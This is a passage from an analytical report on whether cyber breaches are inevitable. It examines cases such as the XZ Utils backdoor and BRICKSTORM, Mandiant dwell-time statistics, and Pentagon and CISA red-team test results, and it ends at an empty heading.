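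A more patient attacker spent over two years gaining the trust of Lasse Collin, who had maintained XZ Utils alone and unpaid for years. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), other unfamiliar accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. By early 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

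Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner into many servers through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was disguised as test files and that a piece needed to activate it appeared only in the downloadable packages. A volunteer who reviewed the public source code would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

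Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in the xz project, noticed that logins on a test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd error messages, and he kept investigating until he found a backdoor in xz. He disclosed it on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), about five weeks after the first release that contained it. The code had reached test editions of several Linux versions but not the stable editions that most servers run. The attacker got into the project and stayed hidden for years but, as far as anyone knows, did not reach the objective.

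Distributors reverted to an older version within days, but deciding what else to distrust took longer. Delalande (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, asked for extra scrutiny of recent changes to the Linux kernel that involved the same person. When an attacker has been a respected colleague for two years, everything he approved becomes suspect, including the work of people he recommended.

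These two cases matter most for institutions whose main assets are not computers. A ministry, a bank or a scientific journal also hires strangers based on documents and interviews, and promotes those who do good work. Such institutions can apply assume breach by, for example, limiting newcomers' authority and requiring a second signature on important decisions. The XZ project lacked the second signature, because one trusted person could publish a release that nobody else had compared with the source code. But such rules take time and goodwill that a project with one exhausted volunteer doesn't have to spare.

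### Hacking agencies that lost their own tools

The US agencies that break into other countries' networks have failed to protect their own attack tools. Starting in August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry worm, which forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Weeks later, Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack, which was even more destructive.

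The cause of the CIA's loss is better documented. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, had copied about a year earlier. An internal CIA task force concluded in October 2017 that the unit that built the tools had neglected its own security. The unit let staff share administrator passwords, had no effective controls on removable drives, and did not separate its most sensitive tools from the rest. The task force added that if the material had gone to a foreign state and not been published, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

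So an organization can employ some of the best attackers in the world and still fail to protect their work. These cases are weaker evidence that outside attackers can beat a strong defender, because Schulte already had legitimate access and nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got theirs.

### Inevitable or negligent

One interpretation of these cases is that breaches are inevitable, because a sufficiently capable attacker gets into any organization, however good its defenses. The victims include a nuclear facility behind an air gap, a security company and Microsoft. Another interpretation is that the victims were negligent because they had left known weaknesses open, and that a competent organization would have kept the attackers out or caught them early.

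Official inquiries mostly support the view that negligence led to these breaches. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys by hand that year after the process caused a major outage, and it had no alert for aging keys. OPM's investigators similarly wrote, in a passage quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016), that basic controls and faster use of new tools could have significantly delayed the theft and might have prevented it.

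Verdicts like these suffer from hindsight. After any breach, investigators can find a missing measure that would have stopped it, because they know which path the attacker took. The defenders had to choose among thousands of possible measures without knowing that path. In the Salt Typhoon case, for example, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) revealed that CISA had withheld a 2022 report on severe weaknesses in US phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the report would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions. But two former officials told Gallagher that the attackers did not get in through SS7, the old telecom protocol whose weaknesses the report described, and used it only for some early reconnaissance.

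The review board partly answers the hindsight objection. It asked other large cloud providers about their practices and found that they already had controls that Microsoft lacked, so it was possible to make the right choices before the attack. Some of those providers had learned from the same adversary. Investigators link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack after which Google redesigned its internal access. But the comparison does not show that Storm-0558 would have failed against the other providers, and nobody knows whether the group tried.

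How much rare skill each attack needed is a better test of the two readings, because negligence explains little about a breach that only a handful of teams in the world could have carried out. The table gives a rough judgment for each case.

| Case | Time undetected | Who noticed | Objective reached | Rare skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | At least a year | Antivirus company abroad | Partly | Yes, throughout |
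| OPM (second intruder) | Eleven months | The agency | Yes | No |
| SolarWinds | Nine months at customers, over a year at the supplier | A customer | Yes | Yes, to stay hidden; unknown for entry |
| Storm-0558 | At least a month, perhaps two years for the key | A customer | Yes | Probably, to use the key; unknown for its theft |
| Salt Typhoon | Up to two years or more | A government agency | Yes | Not for the known entries |
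| North Korean workers | Minutes to years | Employers and investigators | Often | No |
| XZ Utils | Five weeks for the code, over two years for the person | An outside engineer | No | Yes for the code, not for gaining trust |

Of the seven attacks, only Stuxnet clearly needed rare skill from beginning to end. SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and XZ Utils needed unusual skill at some stage, but ordinary weaknesses also helped the attackers. OPM, Salt Typhoon and the North Korean workers needed organization and persistence more than exceptional skill, and better routine security might have kept the attackers out in those three cases, at least at the first attempt. XZ Utils was among the most skillful of the seven and the only one that failed to reach its objective, so skill does not predict success very well.

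Some negligence is close to inevitable in a large organization, so the low skill involved doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a telecom company has 1,000 routers and is so careful that each one has only a 0.1 percent chance of missing an important fix at any given time. If the lapses are independent, the chance that at least one router is exposed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An investigator would be right to call each lapse preventable, but an attacker who can scan all the routers will still usually find an exposed one. The real victims were far less careful than this company, so they could have improved a lot before reaching that limit.

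The negligence also counts less against assume breach than it first appears, because in each case it was mostly a failure to prepare for an attacker who was already inside. Many of the lapses on the review board's list concern what happens after a theft. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful, alerts on badly formed tokens reveal a forger, and keeping logs longer lets investigators see what the intruder took. CISA told Wyden in 2021 that some SolarWinds victims' firewalls had blocked outgoing connections from the Orion server, which stopped the intruders from going further, although it added that not every agency could work this way. British officials told Neuberger that their telecom rules would not necessarily have prevented Salt Typhoon but would have led to faster detection and containment.

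The cases therefore only modestly support the claim that a breach is certain, but they more strongly support the claim that inner defenses are worth their cost. In several, an attentive employee or analyst with access to the right records caught an intruder whom everyone else had missed. FireEye had a record of newly registered phones, the State Department had paid for a better log, and KnowBe4 had restricted its new engineer. Detection came too late to prevent the theft of the emails or FireEye's tools, but it ended operations that might otherwise have continued for years.

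### Attacks that leave no report

Case reports cannot provide a success rate, because most failed attacks are never made public. A company that blocks a state's hackers has little reason to write about it and may not know who they were. Occasionally, a criminal case reveals failed attempts that the public would not otherwise have heard about. Prosecutors in the Arizona case mentioned that the North Korean workers had also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success.

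Undiscovered attacks are also missing, which makes defenders look better than they are. Some operations surface only after years. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation that researchers made public in October 2026, in which a different Chinese group targeted government, defense and infrastructure networks. The dwell times in the table come only from discovered intrusions, so they are weak evidence of how long the best-hidden intruders stay.

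The record is incomplete even for the known cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board had barely begun to investigate Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration removed all its members in 2025, and no comparable inquiry has replaced it. Victims also have reasons to minimize what happened. Microsoft left an explanation it knew was wrong in place for months. House investigators said OPM at first denied that its two breaches were connected. But the investigators also had a political interest, and the committee's Democrats published a rebuttal on the same day as the report that put much of the blame elsewhere.

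Suppose one espionage group attacks 100 companies and gets into five, while another attacks five companies and gets into all five. If every successful intrusion is reported, there will be five case reports for each group, with similar accounts of stolen passwords, missed alerts and slow clean-ups. Nobody could tell from these reports that the first group's targets stopped 95 percent of its attacks while the second group's stopped none.

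## What incident statistics show about entry and detection

Companies that investigate intrusions for clients see many cases beyond the famous ones, and some publish statistics on how attackers got in and how long they stayed. One of the longest series is *M-Trends*, a report that Mandiant (now owned by Google) has published since 2010.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports that attackers were inside for a median of 14 days before being detected, up from 11 in 2024. This median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT worker cases.

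Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that organizations discovered the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told them in another 34 percent. In the remaining 14 percent, the attackers told them, typically in a ransom note.

Mandiant measures its sample in hours of investigation, so it is hard to tell how many intrusions a percentage represents. The rarest industry in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) accounts for 0.2 percent of investigations. If that was a single case, Mandiant carried out roughly 400 to 670 investigations in 2024, allowing for rounding. Its clients are not typical organizations, since they knew about a breach and could pay outside investigators. SecurityWeek (2024) cautions that the figures reflect what Mandiant sees and are not complete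 global statistics.

### Ways in, and a negative time to exploit

Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32 percent of the 2025 intrusions, more than by any other method. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into granting access over the phone, was second at 11 percent.

These percentages cover only the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify. In 2024 Mandiant could not find the starting point in 34 percent of cases, so the 33 percent attributed to exploits that year was about 22 percent of all intrusions. If skilled attackers erase their traces more often than others do, the percentages underrepresent their methods.

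Mandiant and its Google colleagues also estimate the time to exploit, the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. A negative value means attackers used the flaw before a fix existed, as a zero-day. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the averages as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025.

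The average can be minus 7 days, or a week before the fix, even when attackers first exploit most flaws after the fix. For example, if attackers first exploit three flaws 4, 5 and 10 days after the fix and a fourth 47 days before it, the average is minus 7 days, although defenders had time to install the fix for three of the four flaws. The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited.

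Installing fixes promptly still keeps many attackers out. In 2024 Mandiant saw one group exploit a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software as a zero-day. Within two weeks of the flaw's disclosure, Mandiant saw more than a dozen groups exploiting it. A customer that installed the fix quickly could have stopped most of them, but only defenses inside its network could have helped against the first group.

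### Why the median dwell time fell

Mandiant's reports give the following series. The dwell times are medians in days, and "reported from outside" includes reports from the attackers themselves.

| Year | All intrusions | Found internally | Reported from outside | Share found internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
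| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | about 9 | 25 | 52% |

Mandiant described the rise in 2024 as the first since the series began, but its own table has a small one in 2017.

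Part of the long fall in median dwell time comes from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, which ends the dwell time. In 2024 the median for ransomware intrusions was 6 days, and in 49 percent of them the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. When ransomware makes up a larger share of Mandiant's cases, the overall median falls even if no defender has improved. SecurityWeek pointed out that the ransomware attacks that lower the median are successful ones.

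FireEye's *M-Trends 2020* (2020), published when FireEye owned Mandiant, allows a rough estimate of how much ransomware lowered the median dwell time. In the Asia-Pacific region, the median fell from 204 days in 2018 to 54 in 2019. Ransomware made up 18 percent of the 2019 cases, with a dwell time of zero days. Without those cases, the median would have been 94 days. Ransomware therefore explains about 40 days of the 150-day fall, or roughly a quarter, assuming that it had little effect on the 2018 figure.

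Ransomware cannot explain most of the worldwide fall in median time to discovery either. About 60 percent of the 2024 intrusions that did not involve ransomware were discovered within 30 days, so their median was at most 30 days, compared with 205 days for all intrusions in 2014.

Faster detection probably explains much of the rest. Organizations that found intruders themselves took a median of 56 days in 2015 and about 9 in 2025. Warnings from outsiders also came much sooner. Some of this improvement may again reflect a change in the attackers, because gangs that steal data and threaten to publish it announce themselves too, even if they encrypt nothing. The share of intrusions that organizations find on their own has not improved as steadily. It peaked at 62 percent in 2017, fell to 37 percent in 2022, and had partly recovered to 52 percent by 2025.

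Defenders can fail to meet the time condition, D + C < O, even when dwell time is short. Mandiant (2024) noted that its red teams need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, while the median dwell time in 2023 was 10 days. If real attackers were as fast, many would have finished before anyone noticed.

Criminals have also become faster at passing access to one another. In 9 percent of the 2025 investigations, one group broke in and handed its access to another. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. Defenders can have longer than that to prevent the damage. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest activity in the network.

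### Why the overall median reveals little about spies

A median depends on the middle of the distribution, so a minority of very long intrusions barely affects it. Suppose an investigator handles 100 intrusions in a year, of which 80 are criminal and last 7 days each, while 20 are espionage and last 200 days each. The median is 7 days, and it would still be 7 days if the spies stayed hidden for 800 days.

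If better defenses then block 70 of the 80 criminal intrusions, the investigator is left with 10 criminal cases and 20 espionage cases, and the median rises to 800 days. Breaches have fallen by 70 percent, but anyone who looked only at the median would think security had gotten much worse.

A smaller version of this shift probably occurred in 2025. Ransomware fell from 21 to 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations, while espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the attacker groups it observed. Mandiant attributes the increase in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. The increase is therefore weak evidence that defenders have become worse at detection, especially since organizations that found intruders themselves did so slightly faster than the year before.

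Dwell times can rise because defenders search harder. FireEye suggested this happened during an earlier steep rise in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where organizations were paying more attention to security because of the European Union's new data protection law and may have discovered old intrusions as a result.

The distribution of dwell times is more informative than the median. The share of the intrusions that had lasted more than a year fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 7.5 percent in 2024. This doesn't show that spies are staying for less time, because an increase in short criminal intrusions would also lower the share.

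### BRICKSTORM and the logs that ran out

Attackers who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for an average of 393 days, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). Suspected Chinese espionage groups used the backdoor against American law firms, software providers and other companies. This dwell time is a mean, so a few extremely long intrusions may have raised it.

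BRICKSTORM intrusions went undetected for an average of 393 days, while Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. A company that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder on day 393 has lost the logs of the first 303 days, including any record of how the intruder got in. Investigators often could not find the entry point for this reason. Mandiant now advises companies to keep the administrative logs of their network devices for at least a year, but a year's logs would still miss the first four weeks of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

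The BRICKSTORM attackers also left fewer readable traces by putting the backdoor on network appliances and on servers that manage virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. Such systems often cannot run the security software that monitors ordinary computers, and many companies leave them out of their central logs.

The attackers erased some of their traces. In one case they created an account to install the BRICKSTORM backdoor and deleted the account soon afterward. In several others they removed the backdoor itself, and investigators found it only in old backups.

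Other traces looked like routine administration. The attackers logged in with valid passwords, and in at least two cases they used a management server to copy entire virtual machines that held an organization's account data or passwords. They read the files in the copy without switching it on, so the security software inside never ran. One published log shows that they deleted a copy less than half an hour after starting to make it.

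The attackers also prepared for eviction. After one victim began investigating, they installed a new version of BRICKSTORM that would not contact them until a date months later. A company that found no suspicious connections over the next few weeks could have wrongly concluded that the intruders were gone.

However, BRICKSTORM did leave traces. The management servers logged the copying of virtual machines, and several Mandiant customers found the backdoor by searching their backups. Yoder and colleagues recommend treating almost any connection from an appliance to an unfamiliar internet address as suspicious, because appliances normally contact only their manufacturers. Many of the failures therefore occurred because defenders did not collect, keep or examine records, which they can correct. It is less clear whether they could detect an attacker who adapts to these corrections.

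Mandiant warns that a company without logs showing what an intruder took may also have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

### The missing denominator

Like case reports, these statistics leave out nearly all failed attacks. Suppose investigators handle 100 breaches in a year. The attackers' success rate would be 91 percent if they made 110 serious attempts, but 1 percent if they made 10,000. The 100 investigations could be identical in both cases, including the dwell times and entry methods.

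Counting undiscovered breaches would raise the success rate, but it would not show which of the two cases is closer to the truth. If another 100 intruders were undiscovered, the rate with 10,000 attempts would rise from 1 to 2 percent. For most of these attempts to have succeeded, undiscovered breaches would have to outnumber the known ones by about fifty to one.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A team that fails 50 times against one company and gets in on the 51st try has a success rate of about 2 percent per attempt and 100 percent per target. The per-attempt rate is useful for judging a single defensive measure, but the company's directors should care more about the per-target rate, particularly if the attacker loses little by failing.

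FireEye published one figure with a different base, which includes organizations that were not attacked. The figure covers customers of FireEye's monitoring service who had previously hired Mandiant to investigate an incident. In 2019, 31 percent of them suffered another attack within 12 months, the same percentage as in 2018. FireEye counted only attacks that involved unauthorized activity on at least one system and needed further investigation, so blocked emails and failed logins did not qualify.

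If each customer had an independent 31 percent chance of such an attack every year, the chance of at least one in five years would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because attackers target some organizations repeatedly and leave others alone. These customers were also former victims, who may be at higher risk than the average company. Even so, the figure supports the modest version of assume breach, that a breach is likely enough to plan for.

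A count of organizations does not measure the number of attempts. The 69 percent without a new attack may have blocked hundreds of capable intruders, or nobody capable may have tried. Broader surveys that include organizations without a breach have the same limitation and also miss breaches that respondents don't know about.

### What attackers usually achieve

Statements that attackers "usually" succeed can refer to any of the four outcomes. Mandiant's figures don't support the claim that attackers usually gain entry, because they include only cases in which an attacker did. They are consistent with attackers getting into nearly every organization they target or into very few.

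The evidence on concealment is better. In 2024, about 55 percent of investigated intrusions went undiscovered for more than a week, which suggests that intruders usually stay hidden for at least several days. The spies whom investigators find appear to have usually been inside for months.

The figures don't show that intruders usually reach their objective. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that 40 percent of the 2025 incidents involved data theft and that financial gain motivated roughly 30 percent. These groups overlap because many criminals steal data to demand money for it. The true share of incidents involving theft may be higher, because an intruder who erases the logs can hide a theft as well as an entry. But some of the stolen data may not have been what the attacker wanted.

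These percentages don't measure lasting harm. Investigators report that ransomware groups increasingly attack the systems victims need for recovery, including backups and identity services. Help Net Security describes one case in which attackers deleted millions of backup objects from cloud storage and dozens of local backups. Such an intrusion may have a dwell time of only a few days and still do far more damage than a year of spying on email.

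## What authorized attack tests found

Incident statistics leave out nearly all the attacks that fail. Red-team tests include them, because the organization that orders a test knows the attempt took place. The attackers also report what they did and when, so observers can compare this with what the defenders noticed. If a red team logs 40 actions and the defenders raise an alert on 6, the detection rate is 15 percent. Nobody could calculate that rate for a real intruder who erased the logs.

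Authorized attack tests come closer to a controlled experiment than any other evidence about attacks on working networks. They fall short because nobody assigns defenses at random, and the teams, rules and time allowed differ between tests. Most results are secret. The largest public record comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office tests weapons and networks and reports independently to Congress. The office writes a classified report on each military command it assesses and publishes a summary once a year. The summaries mostly describe results with words such as "most" and "generally", so the public does not learn the attackers' success rate.

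### Pentagon tests from FY2015 to FY2025

Many of these tests take place during the training exercises of combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations in a region or in a field such as transport. A test usually lasts one or two weeks.

Starting in FY2015, red teams found military networks harder to get into, according to DOT&E's *FY17 Cybersecurity*. Staff were installing fixes and configuring machines better, and defenders became more likely to detect an intrusion. But the teams could still get in, stay hidden and disrupt missions.

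The teams preferred to use administrator tools that were already on the network, and defenders caught them much more often when they had to bring in unauthorized software. Segmentation and tight privileges therefore help with detection as well as limiting what an intruder can reach, because they force the intruder to use tools that leave clearer traces.

Network size also mattered. The successful defenses that DOT&E observed were on small networks, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams easily stayed hidden on the Air Force's network of about 800,000 users. At one defender per 300 accounts, that network would need almost 2,700 defenders.

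DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* reports that in FY2018 red teams more often had trouble gaining or keeping access. One Army team took part in more than 200 events that year, and in a growing number of them it needed extra time to reach its objectives. This was partly because defenses had improved and partly because the team had too little time to prepare the range of attacks that the adversary it was imitating would have used.

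Some FY2018 results show how much an organization's security depends on its partners and leaders. A red team's break-in at one command allowed a second team to attack a different command that trusted the first. At another major command, senior leaders made it a top priority to fix the weaknesses that testers had found. The staff fixed all of them within 60 days, and the testers confirmed the repairs.

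The next year's findings were bleaker. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reported very few cases in which defenders detected a break-in quickly and then responded effectively. Red teams used stolen passwords to move across networks and take critical information at will. The office also judged that the Pentagon probably could not fix all new flaws in time, because attackers can exploit most of them within 30 days. It advised assuming an intrusion on every system and network. This advice to assume breach is based on test results, although the tests show only that intrusion is likely.

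The pandemic reduced the number of events from 114 in FY2019 to 69 in FY2020, according to DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity*. The office still considered critical missions at high risk.

Some defenders then did much better. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, which covers FY2021, describes red teams having difficulty disrupting critical missions where well-trained staff actively defended networks that used zero-trust concepts. The FY2022 edition, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, reports the best result for defenders in the series: staff in at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so thoroughly that red teams could not penetrate them or move around in them, even when given access. This is direct evidence that capable attackers do not always succeed, at least those with the red teams' level of skill. Red teams still routinely breached network perimeters that year.

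In FY2023, DOT&E assessed nine combatant commands and four armed services. That year's edition of its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that the perimeter was effective at most of them, but defenses against attackers who had already got inside were often lacking. Defenders stopped more attacks than before from reaching their objectives, yet red teams that got inside generally succeeded. Both findings can be true if, for example, defenders went from stopping one intrusion in ten to stopping three in ten, because most intrusions would still succeed.

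More than a decade after senior officials began to recommend assuming a breach, these commands were still better at keeping attackers out than at dealing with those who got in. DOT&E considered this a serious gap because a persistent adversary with enough time is highly likely to get through any perimeter.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives success rates for weapons and other military systems, but not for commands. The office rated 6 of 12 systems survivable in FY2025, meaning they could withstand the expected attacks, compared with 40 of 132 (30 percent) from FY2016 to FY2024. These ratings also cover physical attacks, but cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the shortfalls in FY2025.

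The apparent improvement may be luck. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, at least 6 of 12 would pass about 12 percent of the time. The office also evaluates different systems each year.

The total number of assessments overstates how often red teams tried to disrupt a mission, because it includes tabletop exercises, physical security inspections and tests of the Pentagon's own hacking tools. The table shows the totals from the annual reports alongside the two most informative kinds of test.

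| Fiscal year | All assessments | Measured effects on missions during exercises | Long-duration operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 54 | 29 | At several commands |
| 2019 | 44 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 33 | – | 6 |
| 2021 | 45 | – | At 6 commands, mostly part-time |
| 2022 | 49 | 13 | 6 |
| 2023 | 50 | 15 | At 7 commands |
| 2025 | At least 63 | 16 | 6 |

### Weapons that fell to simple attacks

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's tests of weapon systems. It reported that from 2012 to 2017, testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the systems under development that they tested. A team of two people gained initial access to one system in an hour and full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

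In several tests, there was evidence of an attack or a weakness, but little or nothing was done about it. In one test, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. In another, the testers made a system crash, and its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. When testers returned to one system, only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment had been fixed.

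The officials running these programs often believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. They were partly right, because testers sometimes received access or information that an outsider would have had to obtain. But the testers mostly used simple tools and had far less time than a foreign intelligence service would.

GAO's findings are strong evidence that the Pentagon had neglected the security of its weapons. They are much weaker evidence that a skilled attacker could defeat a good defense, because most of these systems didn't have one.

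### Three civilian networks

CISA has published accounts of tests in which its red team attacked civilian organizations. The accounts cover fewer cases than the Pentagon's record but give much more detail about each.

In 2022 a CISA team spent three months attacking a large critical infrastructure organization with a mature security program. The team got in with deceptive emails and moved across several of the organization's sites, according to *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023). The defenders did not detect the team, even when it acted conspicuously to provoke a response.

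Although the team got in and stayed hidden, it failed to reach the sensitive business systems it was after. A second login step kept it out of one, and it ran out of time before it could carry out its plan for another. A real attacker with a few more months might have reached them.

CISA attacked a federal agency in early 2023 without warning its defenders. The team first exploited a known flaw in a web server that the agency had not updated. It lacked the passwords to move from there into the agency's Windows network, so it sent phishing emails to employees, one of which worked. It then found unprotected administrator passwords and took over the service that controls every Windows account.

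The agency's defenders did not notice any of this for about five months. CISA had told a few insiders about the vulnerable server soon after breaking in, but the agency took more than two weeks to update it and did not search it thoroughly for intruders. The team also used the agency's connections to reach partner organizations. According to the team's account, *CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization Highlights the Necessity of Defense-in-Depth* (2024), the defenders relied too heavily on lists of known threats and had too few logs to recognize unfamiliar behavior.

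The third target was another critical infrastructure organization, which CISA attacked for about three months. The team failed to get in by email, then found a backdoor that an earlier security tester had left on a server. According to *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the team took over the organization's Windows accounts and several sensitive business systems. This time the defenders saw early signs of the intrusion, but they were slow to act on them.

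| Target | Length or time undetected | Defenders' response | Objective reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, 2022 | Three months, undetected throughout | None | No |
| Federal agency, 2023 | About five months undetected | Slow repair of one server | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure, published 2024 | About three months | Saw early activity but did not act promptly | Yes |

CISA got into all three networks and reached its objective in two, but these rates may not be typical. The agency publishes these accounts to teach other defenders, and an attack that failed on the first day would teach them less. The tests are more reliable evidence of which defenses held for a while. The team that took over the federal agency had to start again with a new method because the access it first gained did not extend to the rest of the network, and a second login step protected the first organization's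 most important system.

### Tests of zero-trust networks

The Pentagon's expensive mistake with Joint Regional Security Stacks shows why it needs to test its defenses before relying on them. These room-sized sets of equipment were supposed to centralize the protection of military networks. The Army and Air Force began installing them in 2016 without the independent security tests that major purchases normally require. DOT&E reported that by FY2019 several assessments had indicated that the equipment did not help against realistic attacks, but the installation continued. Poor test results for the version on the Pentagon's secret network later contributed to a decision to shut down the existing equipment there.

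Earlier in the adoption of zero trust, in FY2020, DOT&E helped lead attack tests of a version of Microsoft's Office 365 that applied zero-trust principles. The initial results suggested that this design, if properly implemented, could be significantly more secure than the Pentagon's perimeter defenses. DOT&E carried out 15 more assessments in FY2021 and concluded that the design better protected the Pentagon's data.

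The architecture's share of the benefit is hard to tell. DOT&E said the benefit depends on defenders having proper tools, staff and training, and its best results came from networks that had both zero-trust features and skilled defenders. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks with both, with only one or the other, and with neither, and the public record contains no such comparison. Defenders of some small headquarters networks had already succeeded in FY2017, before the Pentagon had a zero-trust strategy, so skilled staff can achieve a lot without the full architecture.

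Partial adoption also leaves gaps. In FY2022, DOT&E found that commands still struggled to limit privileges and divide up their networks. Local defenders also depended on protections run by higher-level organizations and did not know when these failed. A year later, DOT&E had still not seen a complete implementation that combined features such as continuous login checks, micro-segmentation and automated analysis.

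Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email, documents and other office work, has the most impressive score. In a Pentagon assessment, it completed all 91 activities required for the target level of zero trust and 60 of the 61 additional activities for the advanced level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared network, has built a set of zero-trust tools called Thunderdome, which the Pentagon measures against the same activities.

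These scores mostly measure how closely an organization follows the list. Flank Speed met over 98 percent of the advanced activities, but that does not mean it would stop 98 percent of attacks, because the missing activity might be trivial or might be the one an attacker needs. An organization can also carry out an activity without gaining much from it. In FY2022 DOT&E observed many efforts to improve logging and analysis across the Pentagon but found it unclear whether they worked.

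Using red teams to check the items makes the score more credible, because testers can find controls that exist only on paper. But the score still does not show whether the mission would survive an attack. Testing that would require a red team to attack the service while a fleet relied on it, and observers to record whether the fleet could still plan and communicate. The list is a reasonable way to track adoption, but an agency should not treat a high score as a substitute for this test.

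Even a mission test depends on testers collecting the right data. In 2024, the Air Force tested a new version of DCAPES, its system for planning deployments, but the testers departed from the approved plan and collected only surveys. DOT&E therefore could not judge whether the system would survive a cyberattack. The Air Force still approved it for full deployment.

### How the tests understate real attackers

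Red teams are short of skilled people. In FY2019 DOT&E wrote that most of its teams operated at the level of a moderate threat or below, and that none could routinely imitate the most advanced states. The skills of several certified teams had declined so much that the office could no longer use them effectively. By FY2023 the teams had lost many experienced members, some to better-paid private jobs.

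Finding people who can play a first-rate attacker is harder than paying for an individual test. In FY2020 DOT&E put the cost of assessing a large exercise at $400,000 to $800,000, compared with $8 million to $18 million for the exercise itself.

Red teams also have too little time to show what a persistent attacker could do. If a team had a 20 percent chance of getting through a perimeter in two weeks, the perimeter would look effective in four tests out of five. But if an attacker had the same independent chance in each of 13 two-week periods, the chance of getting in within six months would be 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 95 percent. That figure would be lower if the attacker tried the most promising routes first, and higher if new flaws kept appearing.

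The Pentagon runs some longer tests for this reason. In FY2023, three red teams spent about six months inside and around the networks of several headquarters, using real intelligence to choose targets. DOT&E found that such operations reveal subtler and more widespread weaknesses than short ones. Even these tests lasted only about half as long as the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

Law and caution restrict the teams further. They cannot blackmail an employee or break into a supplier that has not agreed to a test, so they cannot fully reproduce an operation like SolarWinds. In FY2021 and FY2022, the Pentagon's contracts also did not allow it to independently test cloud companies' own infrastructure, the kind that Storm-0558 exploited at Microsoft in 2023. Its newer cloud contracts require realistic tests.

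Defenders who detect a red team's familiar software may not be able to detect a foreign intelligence service that writes its own. In FY2023 the office supported work on a way to change the recognizable features of red-team software so that virus scanners would no longer detect it.

A test team's failure to break into a network is weak evidence that the network could withstand a top-tier state. A successful break-in is more informative, because if a moderately skilled team can break in within two weeks, a better team with more time probably could too.

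### How they overstate them

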